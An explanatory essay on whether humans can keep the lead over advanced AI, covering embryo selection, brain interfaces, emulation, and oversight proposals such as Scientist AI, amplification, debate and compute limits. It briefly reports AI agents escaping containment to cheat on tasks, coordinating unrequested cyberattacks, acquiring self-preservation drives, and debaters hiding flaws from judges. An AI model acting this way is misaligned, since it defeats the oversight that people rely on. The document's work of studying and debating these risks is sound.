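The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a middle position in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He used *aligned* to describe an AI that tries to do what its operators want. He argued that an unaligned AI could still be a good successor if it cared about things people would be glad to see flourish. He thought working out which AIs would be good successors was an important and neglected problem, partly because the answer could provide a fallback if alignment proved too hard. He also warned that people would sympathise too readily with machines that behaved like them.

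Others would postpone the decision. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends as long as it needs considering what future it wants. People might eventually choose AI successors, but only after long deliberation. The proposal avoids an irreversible mistake, but it requires rival countries and companies to wait as well, and someone has to decide when the reflection has gone on long enough.

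AI systems could also flourish without replacing anyone. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, so AI systems would lose very little if people kept the Sun and its planets. The argument from greater value therefore supports creating such systems somewhere, but gives almost no support to human extinction. People would still depend on more powerful AI systems to respect the arrangement, much as gorillas depend on people to respect their reserves.

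Carlsmith urges people to approach AI with gentleness, but he also illustrates the danger of this. His example is Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaska's bears and spent thirteen summers among them before one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003.

### Knowledge that no person has

Successionists and their critics also disagree about what makes knowledge valuable. Suppose machines work out what dark matter is long after the last person has died. Whether that discovery would be any good depends on why knowledge is worth having.

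| What makes knowledge valuable | People use an answer that no mind understands | Conscious AI systems understand the answer after people are gone | Unconscious machines store the answer after people are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is useful to people | Valuable | Worthless | Worthless |
| People understand it | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless |
| Some conscious mind understands it | Worthless | Valuable | Worthless |
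| It is true and something has recorded it | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable |

Few people hold only one of these views. The microbiologist would be pleased if her compound cured patients, and more pleased if she understood why. The Fields medallists who protested against OpenAI's methods care most about human understanding, so they would find little consolation in a universe full of theorems proved by machines.

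Faggella's criteria fit the view that any conscious mind would be an acceptable successor. Sutton's position is less clear, because he defines his stages of the universe by intelligence and design, not experience. If intelligence matters for its own sake, unconscious machines could carry on science perfectly well, but if experience is what matters, their discoveries would have no value without a conscious being to appreciate them.

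Even someone who values understanding in any mind, human or AI, might regret the end of human science. They could be glad that AIs had made a discovery and still wish that humans had made it themselves.

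## Could human minds be improved fast enough to keep the lead?

People who don't want AI successors could try to make humans more capable. They might select embryos for intelligence, connect brains to computers, copy brains into software or merge with AI. Companies already sell embryo selection, but it would probably add only a few IQ points, and the children won't start doing research until about 2050. The other routes might eventually do more, but no implant has yet made a healthy person a better thinker, and nobody has copied a human brain.

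### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score* for intelligence, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score. This changes which of several possible siblings is born, but doesn't make any of them more intelligent.

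The average gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, the IQs it predicts for the whole population have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*². Embryos from the same parents have only half the population's genetic variance, so their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*²/2). The embryo with the highest score therefore has an expected advantage over the average embryo of

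*E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Variation in IQ the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 11% | 4.1 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
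| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real adults, then selected among them using a genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The average gain was about 3 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, slightly less than the formula gives. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos.

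Scores have improved since then. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, cite a figure of up to 11 per cent of the variance among unrelated people. Scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well, because they partly reflect differences between families. In September 2026 the company Nucleus Genomics claimed a gain of "14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without the score, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the company puts the real benefit at about 7 points. That fits the formula if the score explains 19 per cent of the variance, as Nucleus claims. A week earlier, an advertising watchdog had found that the company's evidence didn't show it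 could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Nobody knows whether a genetic score could ever explain 50 per cent of the variation in intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants explain at least 33 per cent, which would allow a maximum gain of 9 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a later study of siblings to put the limit at 14 per cent, or 6 points. Nucleus claims to have passed that limit already, but its figure is adjusted for random error in a short reasoning test. If only 60 per cent of the variation in such a test reflected real differences in ability, a limit of 14 per cent for test results would be about 23 per cent for ability, and the best of ten embryos would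 gain nearly 8 points, close to the earlier estimate of 9.

Individual children will vary far more than these averages suggest. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. Even on favourable assumptions, their child's IQ could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100. Height is easier to predict than IQ, but when the researchers looked at 28 large families, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest as an adult in only a quarter of them. There is little evidence from children whose parents actually chose them this way, and *Foretelling the Future* notes that most data on screening come from modelling.

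Small average gains could still matter for science, because they have a larger effect at the extremes of the range. An average gain of 7 IQ points would make scores above 145 three or four times as common among the selected children. But if parents selected one child in a hundred this way, the generation would have only 2 or 3 per cent more people with scores that high.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could allow much larger changes. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain. Repeating the selection over several generations would help more. A laboratory could grow eggs and sperm from the best embryos, combine them and select again, all before any child was born.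 Nobody has yet produced a child this way.

### A generation's delay

A child conceived in December 2026 might finish a doctorate in about 2054. AI systems took about nine months, from February to November 2026, to go from the First Proof test questions to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In Restrepo's model of science, people keep their share of research only if their work grows as fast as the computing power devoted to research. By the estimates he cites, the world's computing power doubled about every 19 months between 2007 and 2023. If enhancement doubled every human scientist's output, it would offset only about 19 months of that growth. Raising the IQ of some of the next generation by a few points would offset much less.

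Enhanced people would have a better chance of leading research if AI progress stalled. They could also help understand what machines discover, even if they no longer made most of the discoveries.

### Should parents select for intelligence?

In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that screening embryos for diseases influenced by many genes wasn't ready for clinical use. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) adds that nobody should use such tests to choose nonmedical traits. Companies sell them anyway, including Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

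Parents might also select for something they don't want. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of Karavani's team, genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are correlated with risks of anorexia and autism, and the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that the scores also partly measure social circumstances, because genetically similar people often live in similar places.

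Many people see selection for intelligence as a return to eugenics, which led governments in the early twentieth century to sterilise people they considered inferior. Defenders reply that parents would now choose freely, and at least one ethicist argues they have a duty to select the best child they can. Free choices could still put pressure on other parents, who might fear their children would fall behind. IVF is also expensive and physically demanding, so rich families would probably benefit first. If their children were the only people who could follow the most advanced science, humanity might keep its lead while most people depended on experts they couldn't understand, much as they might otherwise depend on machines.

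### Brain-computer interfaces

A *brain-computer interface* reads brain activity through electrodes or other sensors, and some can also stimulate the brain. Trials of implants have mostly involved people with paralysis or other serious conditions. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly could communicate through an implant at 62 words a minute. This was a major improvement for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly through the implant than by talking.

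Some people hope that much faster interfaces between brains and computers will let them keep up with AI. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, traces this hope to a picture of the brain as a fast computer held back by slow hands and a slow mouth. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has said it aims to increase the flow of information between people and machines until people reach a "symbiosis" with AI.

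The brain may be slower than this picture suggests. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed many human activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) and, as Jiang reports, found that people typically process about 10 bits of task-relevant information a second. For example, a fast typist might press ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. How hard the typist presses each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

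Conversation seems similar. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was and estimated that spoken English carries about 13 bits a second. An earlier study of many languages put the figure at 39. Even 13 may be too high, since listeners can use gestures and shared knowledge to predict some words better than the model can.

Zheng and Meister count only the choices that affect the result. When someone solves a Rubik's cube, her hands and nervous system make hundreds of tiny adjustments to her grip, but she decides which face to turn only a few times a second. An implant could carry out her decision sooner, but she would still have to make it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half-jokingly, that typing with a very advanced Neuralink device might convey information about as fast as a phone call.

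All these measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Jiang accepts this but gives reasons to doubt that such a stream exists. Mammals' brains differ in size by a factor of several thousand, yet their main electrical rhythms run at similar speeds, perhaps because brains evolved to control muscles that work at similar speeds. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how fast abstract thinking could become. An implant may also pick up words a person considers and rejects, so she has to choose which ones to send, and that takes time too.

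The benefit of a faster interface also depends on how much of the work is typing and reading. Ordinary computers have already taken over much of the graph-plotting and other preparation that filled Licklider's working hours. If a mathematician spends a tenth of her working day typing, instantaneous typing would make her only about 11 per cent faster.

People also hope that implants could put knowledge or skills straight into the brain. But a skill such as playing the piano depends on the strength and shape of a person's hands, as well as years of correcting mistakes, so one pianist's brain activity wouldn't fit another's body. Jiang leaves open whether facts would be easier to transfer. Even if they were, someone who could remember every line of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might still not understand why it worked.

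### Copying a brain

*Whole-brain emulation* would copy a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its thinking. It could give people some of AI's main advantages, since many copies of an emulated mathematician could work at once, perhaps much faster than the original person.

Scientists have started by mapping much smaller brains. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a *connectome*, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain and matched part of the wiring to recordings of neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos.

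Recordings matter because a wiring diagram of any size doesn't fully show how neurons respond to one another, how chemicals alter their behaviour or how connections change as an animal learns. Scientists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still couldn't reproduce everything the worm does.

Emulations would also have to compete with AI for computers, and a detailed emulation might need far more computing power than the brain's own thinking does. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's methods, including inefficient ones, while an AI system can use whatever works best.

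If emulation succeeded, an emulated mathematician's results might still count as human knowledge, because she would presumably think and understand as she did before. But her colleagues who had not been emulated would have as much trouble keeping up with her as with a machine. And if people needed advanced AI to build the emulations, AI might have taken over most research before the first emulation was ready.

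### Merging with AI

People might avoid competing with AI by becoming part of the same system. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI could form a new kind of evolutionary individual, as separate cells once combined into larger organisms. People shape AI, which increasingly shapes what they think and do. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (Dolgonosov, 2026) quotes their suggestion that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

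People could become a permanent part of a larger system while contributing less and less of its thinking. Mitochondria are a discouraging precedent. They are still essential because they supply most of a human cell's energy, but they don't control the cell. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that probably had more than a thousand genes. Human mitochondria now carry instructions for only 13 proteins, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for nearly all the others they need.

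Dolgonosov expects people's role to shrink towards setting goals and problems as AI develops. His mathematical model of how fast a civilisation's knowledge grows treats AI as part of the civilisation and counts human and AI knowledge together, so knowledge in the model could keep growing after people had stopped producing any.

At 10 bits a second, a person leading a merged system could give it very few instructions. If they separately directed each of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents, they could answer one yes-or-no question from each about every 17 minutes.

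A few bits can matter a great deal, though, as in Ashby's example of the two plumbers. A person could decide which disease a thousand agents should study, and people would still lead on aims and decisions. But this would be amplification only if she understood what the agents found. If she approved whatever goals the system suggested, the system would work just as well without her.

### Enhancement during a halt

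Some people who put enhancement at the centre of their plans accept that it is too slow to win a race with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods, wants a worldwide halt to the development of more advanced AI. He hopes more intelligent people could eventually find a safe way forward. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic enhancement. Their case for combining enhancement with a halt is roughly this:

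1. Today's researchers probably can't work out how to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it.
2. Much more intelligent researchers would have a better chance.
3. Producing them will take decades.
4. So people should stop developing more capable AI until those researchers have grown up and done the work.

The plan needs a halt because enhancement would probably come too late without one. But the halt would have to last about 25 years, through many elections and changes of government in rival countries. During that time, people would keep their lead because of the halt rather than enhancement.

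The gains would also have to be much larger than embryo selection offers today. An extra 7 IQ points might make a good researcher slightly better, but seems unlikely to decide whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen is interested in stronger methods for this reason, but those methods would need years of safety testing before anyone could responsibly use them to have a child.

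More intelligent people wouldn't necessarily be more cautious. They might become the sinister elite that Vinge feared. Even well-meaning people might disagree about AI as much as today's researchers do, and some could use their abilities to build superintelligence sooner.

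## Could AI be built and governed so that people keep the lead?

Genetic enhancement would come too late without a long halt to AI development, so most plans for keeping the human lead focus on AI itself. Researchers have proposed building AI that answers questions but has no goals, and training AI under human supervision, which would be strengthened as the AI improves. Others want governments to limit how capable AI may become, or to reserve certain decisions for people. None of these proposals would make unaided people better than machines at chess again. A limit on capability could protect people's advantage in fields where they still have one, but the other proposals are mainly meant to keep people in charge of goals and decisions.

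### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to separate intelligence from the pursuit of goals. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks, and others that worked together on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He suspects that AI systems pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating people, and that training them to achieve results makes this worse.

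*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called *Scientist AI*. It has a *world model*, which generates theories to explain data, and an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Given data about an illness, it would weigh several possible causes and suggest the experiment most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiment and add the results to the data.

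Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed design:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If an advertisement says a drug is safe, the data record only that the advertisement said so.
2. A *Predictor* learns to estimate the probability of any statement, including whether the drug really is safe. An *Explainer* suggests intermediate statements that bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.
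3. A *guardrail* compares the probability of some specified harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

Suppose the probability of harm is 1 per cent if the system stays silent and 2 per cent if it answers. Answering roughly doubles the odds of harm, from 1:99 to 2:98. A guardrail that allowed the odds to rise by at most 50 per cent would withhold the answer.

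Developers must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, because it might then learn to steer events. But some forecasts come true because people believe them. If the system gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing, customers may stay calm, while a forecast of 90 per cent could make them withdraw their money, so both forecasts might be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that, in this design, the choice between them arises in the software around the Predictor and not in the Predictor itself. That software would follow rules that people had written in advance, so somebody would still have to decide which future the rules should favour.

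Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that fit the training objective about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, but if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

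They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the proof doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the probability could be close to 1 per cent, because one false belief about which conversations are harmful could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

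Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, hopes to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. But its researchers have not finished a method for rewriting the training data, and they have not yet tested many of their assumptions. They also say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises, so LawZero would have to keep up with much richer companies. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and other controls, which would help if the Predictor turned out to be wrong.

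Even a perfectly safe Scientist AI could take over from people as the main producer of knowledge. It would generate the theories and select the experiments, while people chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Whether this counted as amplification would depend on whether people understood the theories. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the system prefers short causal explanations, as human scientists do. But they accept that many of its quick answers will be hard to interpret fully, just as a physicist can't put into words all her intuitions about flowing water.

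### Tools against agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also wanted to avoid a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described *Comprehensive AI Services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. To develop a drug, people might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and another to predict side effects. Other services would improve AI itself, so progress could accelerate without anyone building a machine with long-term plans of its own. Drexler thought such services could together do anything people might want from a superintelligent agent.

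The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against relying on tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016):

1. A tool that only gives advice must wait for a person to act on it, so an agent is faster and cheaper.
2. An agent can also choose what to read, which experiments to try and how long to think about each problem, so it gives better answers.
3. Companies and countries that use agents will therefore outcompete those that use only tools.

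The events of 2026 mostly support Gwern. Agents produced the Navier–Stokes result, and OpenAI relies on them heavily for its own research. Drexler's defenders could reply that these agents often resemble his services, since the Navier–Stokes agents worked on a single problem and then stopped. But an agent given a limited task can still act beyond it, as the agents that broke out of their containment showed.

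Tools are also easy to turn into agents. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and tell it what happened. Their later safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way. They propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail against such misuse, but they say laws and treaties would be necessary too. If Gwern is right about competition, those rules would have to restrain people who had much to gain by breaking them.

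### Splitting up hard questions

Some researchers accept that AI will become more capable than people and look for ways to supervise it anyway. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei describe *iterated amplification*:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the easier questions.
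3. The person combines their answers.
4. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI and a harder question.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a trial shows that a drug prevents strokes. She asks one copy of an AI whether the researchers assigned patients at random, another whether many dropped out, and a third whether the difference could be due to chance. The third copy finds that 30 of 1,000 patients had strokes with the drug and 50 of 1,000 without it, so the drug seems to have prevented about 20 strokes per 1,000, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37. The doctor combines the answers and concludes that the drug probably works.

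After training on many such examples, the AI can assess a whole trial in one step. The doctor can then ask whether hospitals should adopt the drug, and give each copy of the AI a different trial to assess. If every question splits into ten, an answer after three rounds draws on a thousand small steps, though she never reads more than ten answers at a time.

The AI would learn to reason in ways that people had approved, which could keep people in the lead on aims and decisions. But the method improves the AI only while a person working with several copies of it does better than one copy alone. In chess, the advantage of adding a person has almost disappeared. The person must also split a question into parts without losing anything important, and recognise good answers to those parts.

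Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The AI learned to solve them without seeing the correct answers. However, a short program took the person's place, and the puzzles were easy to split into smaller problems.

Books are harder. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. People could judge most of the steps without reading the book. Only about 5 per cent of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, and many read like lists of events. The model was much weaker than today's, but the result illustrates a real difficulty, since a theme that runs through a novel may not stand out in any one passage.

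Claude's 2026 translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence that some very hard problems can be split into parts, but Lean checked the parts, and mathematicians had already found the proof. Open-ended research looks harder to supervise this way. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test abandoned good hypotheses too early, and someone who checked only their code and calculations might have missed the mistake.

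#### Debate

A person may find it easier to judge an AI's argument if a second AI is trying to expose its flaws. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth. In the drug example, one system might claim that the trial was sound and the other might point to patients who had dropped out. The doctor would then have to check only that point.

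In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked participants questions about stories they hadn't read. Participants were right 88 per cent of the time after following a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60 per cent without help. This is encouraging, but the participants lacked only the text, which they could easily have understood. When AI surpasses people, people may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the argument.

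*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) used games between language models to study how well a weaker supervisor can oversee a stronger AI. It measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points weaker expects about one point from every eleven games. With a gap of that size, it estimated that supervision would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time in catching hidden flaws in code. The games are simple stand-ins for real supervision, but they suggest that it could fail often and that debate won't work equally well for every task.

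A dishonest debater might also hide a mistake in an argument so long that neither its opponent nor the judge can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves that a different kind of debate can prevent this. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second AI estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second AI doesn't have to find the exact mistake. The result holds only if small errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion. A long mathematical proof may not meet this condition, because one false step can invalidate it.

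### Limits on capability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would rather people didn't build AI they can't supervise. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he proposes prohibiting systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AlphaFold would be acceptable because it is extremely good at a narrow task and doesn't act by itself. Aguirre would make developers legally responsible for harm from the riskiest systems, and would limit the computing power that anyone could use:

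- Training a model could take at most 10<sup>27</sup> operations.
- Running it could take at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

A computer working at that speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days. It would also have the computing power of 100 to 10,000 human brains, according to estimates Restrepo cites. The limits alone therefore wouldn't guarantee that machines stayed below human ability, so Aguirre combines them with other rules.

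Fixed limits also loosen as algorithms improve. If developers keep tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations five years from now could match one that would take 243 times as many today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits, and might eventually have to regulate computers that ordinary businesses own.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Bengio and others signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Critics can fairly ask how scientists would reach that agreement about something nobody had built, but having no way to gather evidence of safety beforehand would also be a reason not to build it.

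If such limits worked, they would preserve more of the human lead than any other proposal. People with tools could remain better than AI alone in many fields, and AI would have fewer chances to take over decisions.

#### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to having the evaluators, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can warn the public about a dangerous model, but only someone with the power to stop its development can slow it.

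According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since published a second essay listing five things that AI legislation should include. OpenAI has agreed to admit evaluators in at least some form. It has also suggested tracking progress by the *perplexity* of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text before later training teaches them to reason and follow instructions. A common measure would make an agreement on pace easier to check. But later training can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without changing the base model's perplexity, so companies could keep to a limit on perplexity and still progress quickly.

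Meanwhile, AI companies have kept competing. OpenAI has produced another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has become the first leading AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, as CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* notes. Investors may now object if Anthropic slows down while its rivals don't. Bengio told CBS that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

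#### The case against limits

If the United States limited its companies and China didn't, China might take the lead in AI and use it for military advantage. The same worry discourages China from limiting its own companies first. Each country could check some of the other's AI development, because the largest data centres are hard to hide, but improved algorithms are much easier to conceal. An agreement would therefore work best while advanced AI still requires enormous numbers of chips.

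The American government has preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a non-binding accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, according to Axios. The talks could eventually lead to limits, but neither government has accepted any.

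Limits on AI could also lead to deaths. If more capable AI would find a treatment that saved a million people a year, a five-year delay would mean five million more deaths. This is a strong argument against stopping all AI research, but a weaker one against Aguirre's proposal, which would still allow specialised medical systems. The number of deaths depends on how many discoveries need AI that is general and autonomous as well as capable, which nobody knows.

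Finally, limits might concentrate power. A government that licensed every large computer would have great control over research, and it could exempt its own army. Existing companies might welcome rules that kept out new competitors. But an unrestricted race could also leave one company or country with the only superintelligence, so a fair comparison has to count this risk on both sides.

### Decisions reserved for people

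Even without limits on AI, people could refuse to give it certain decisions, but they would need to settle this before the most capable systems arrive. thezvi argues that once people have built a superintelligence, they will face great pressure to hand the future over to it, and every known alternative will look worse in some way. He thinks it isn't enough for companies to say they don't plan a handover, and that having no better plan is a reason not to build superintelligence at all.

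Governments and courts have already reserved some roles for people. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. American and British courts have ruled that only a person can be named as the inventor on a patent. The patent rule may do little to keep people inventing, however, because a company whose AI designs a new drug has a strong incentive to exaggerate its scientists' part in the work.

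A decision reserved for people becomes a formality when they approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can review a medical claim properly in that time. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

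Longer reviews wouldn't be enough if reviewers couldn't spot mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because someone appears to be overseeing them.

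Planting mistakes is a better test of whether people are really making the decisions than counting how often they overrule a machine. Someone who approves 99 per cent of a machine's recommendations might be careless, or the machine might be excellent. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether staff notice them. A laboratory could likewise add badly flawed experiments to the list its scientists have to approve. If the scientists approve most of them, the laboratory should stop describing its research as under human control.

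Factual decisions become harder to reserve for people as machines improve. A hospital, for example, has good reason to discourage doctors from overruling a program that is nearly always right. Decisions about aims are different, because a country that would rather study childhood diseases than ageing isn't making a factual mistake, even if a machine could find treatments for either.

People still need to know where their choices will lead, and they may have to ask the AI. If an AI system praises one project and lists every risk of another, it has largely made the choice for them. They could get a second account from a different company's system, or from something like Scientist AI if it works.

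People also need to be able to manage without an AI's answer if they reject it. A hospital can give its doctors the right to reject a program's diagnosis, but if it has stopped training them to diagnose patients themselves, they won't be able to replace that diagnosis with their own.
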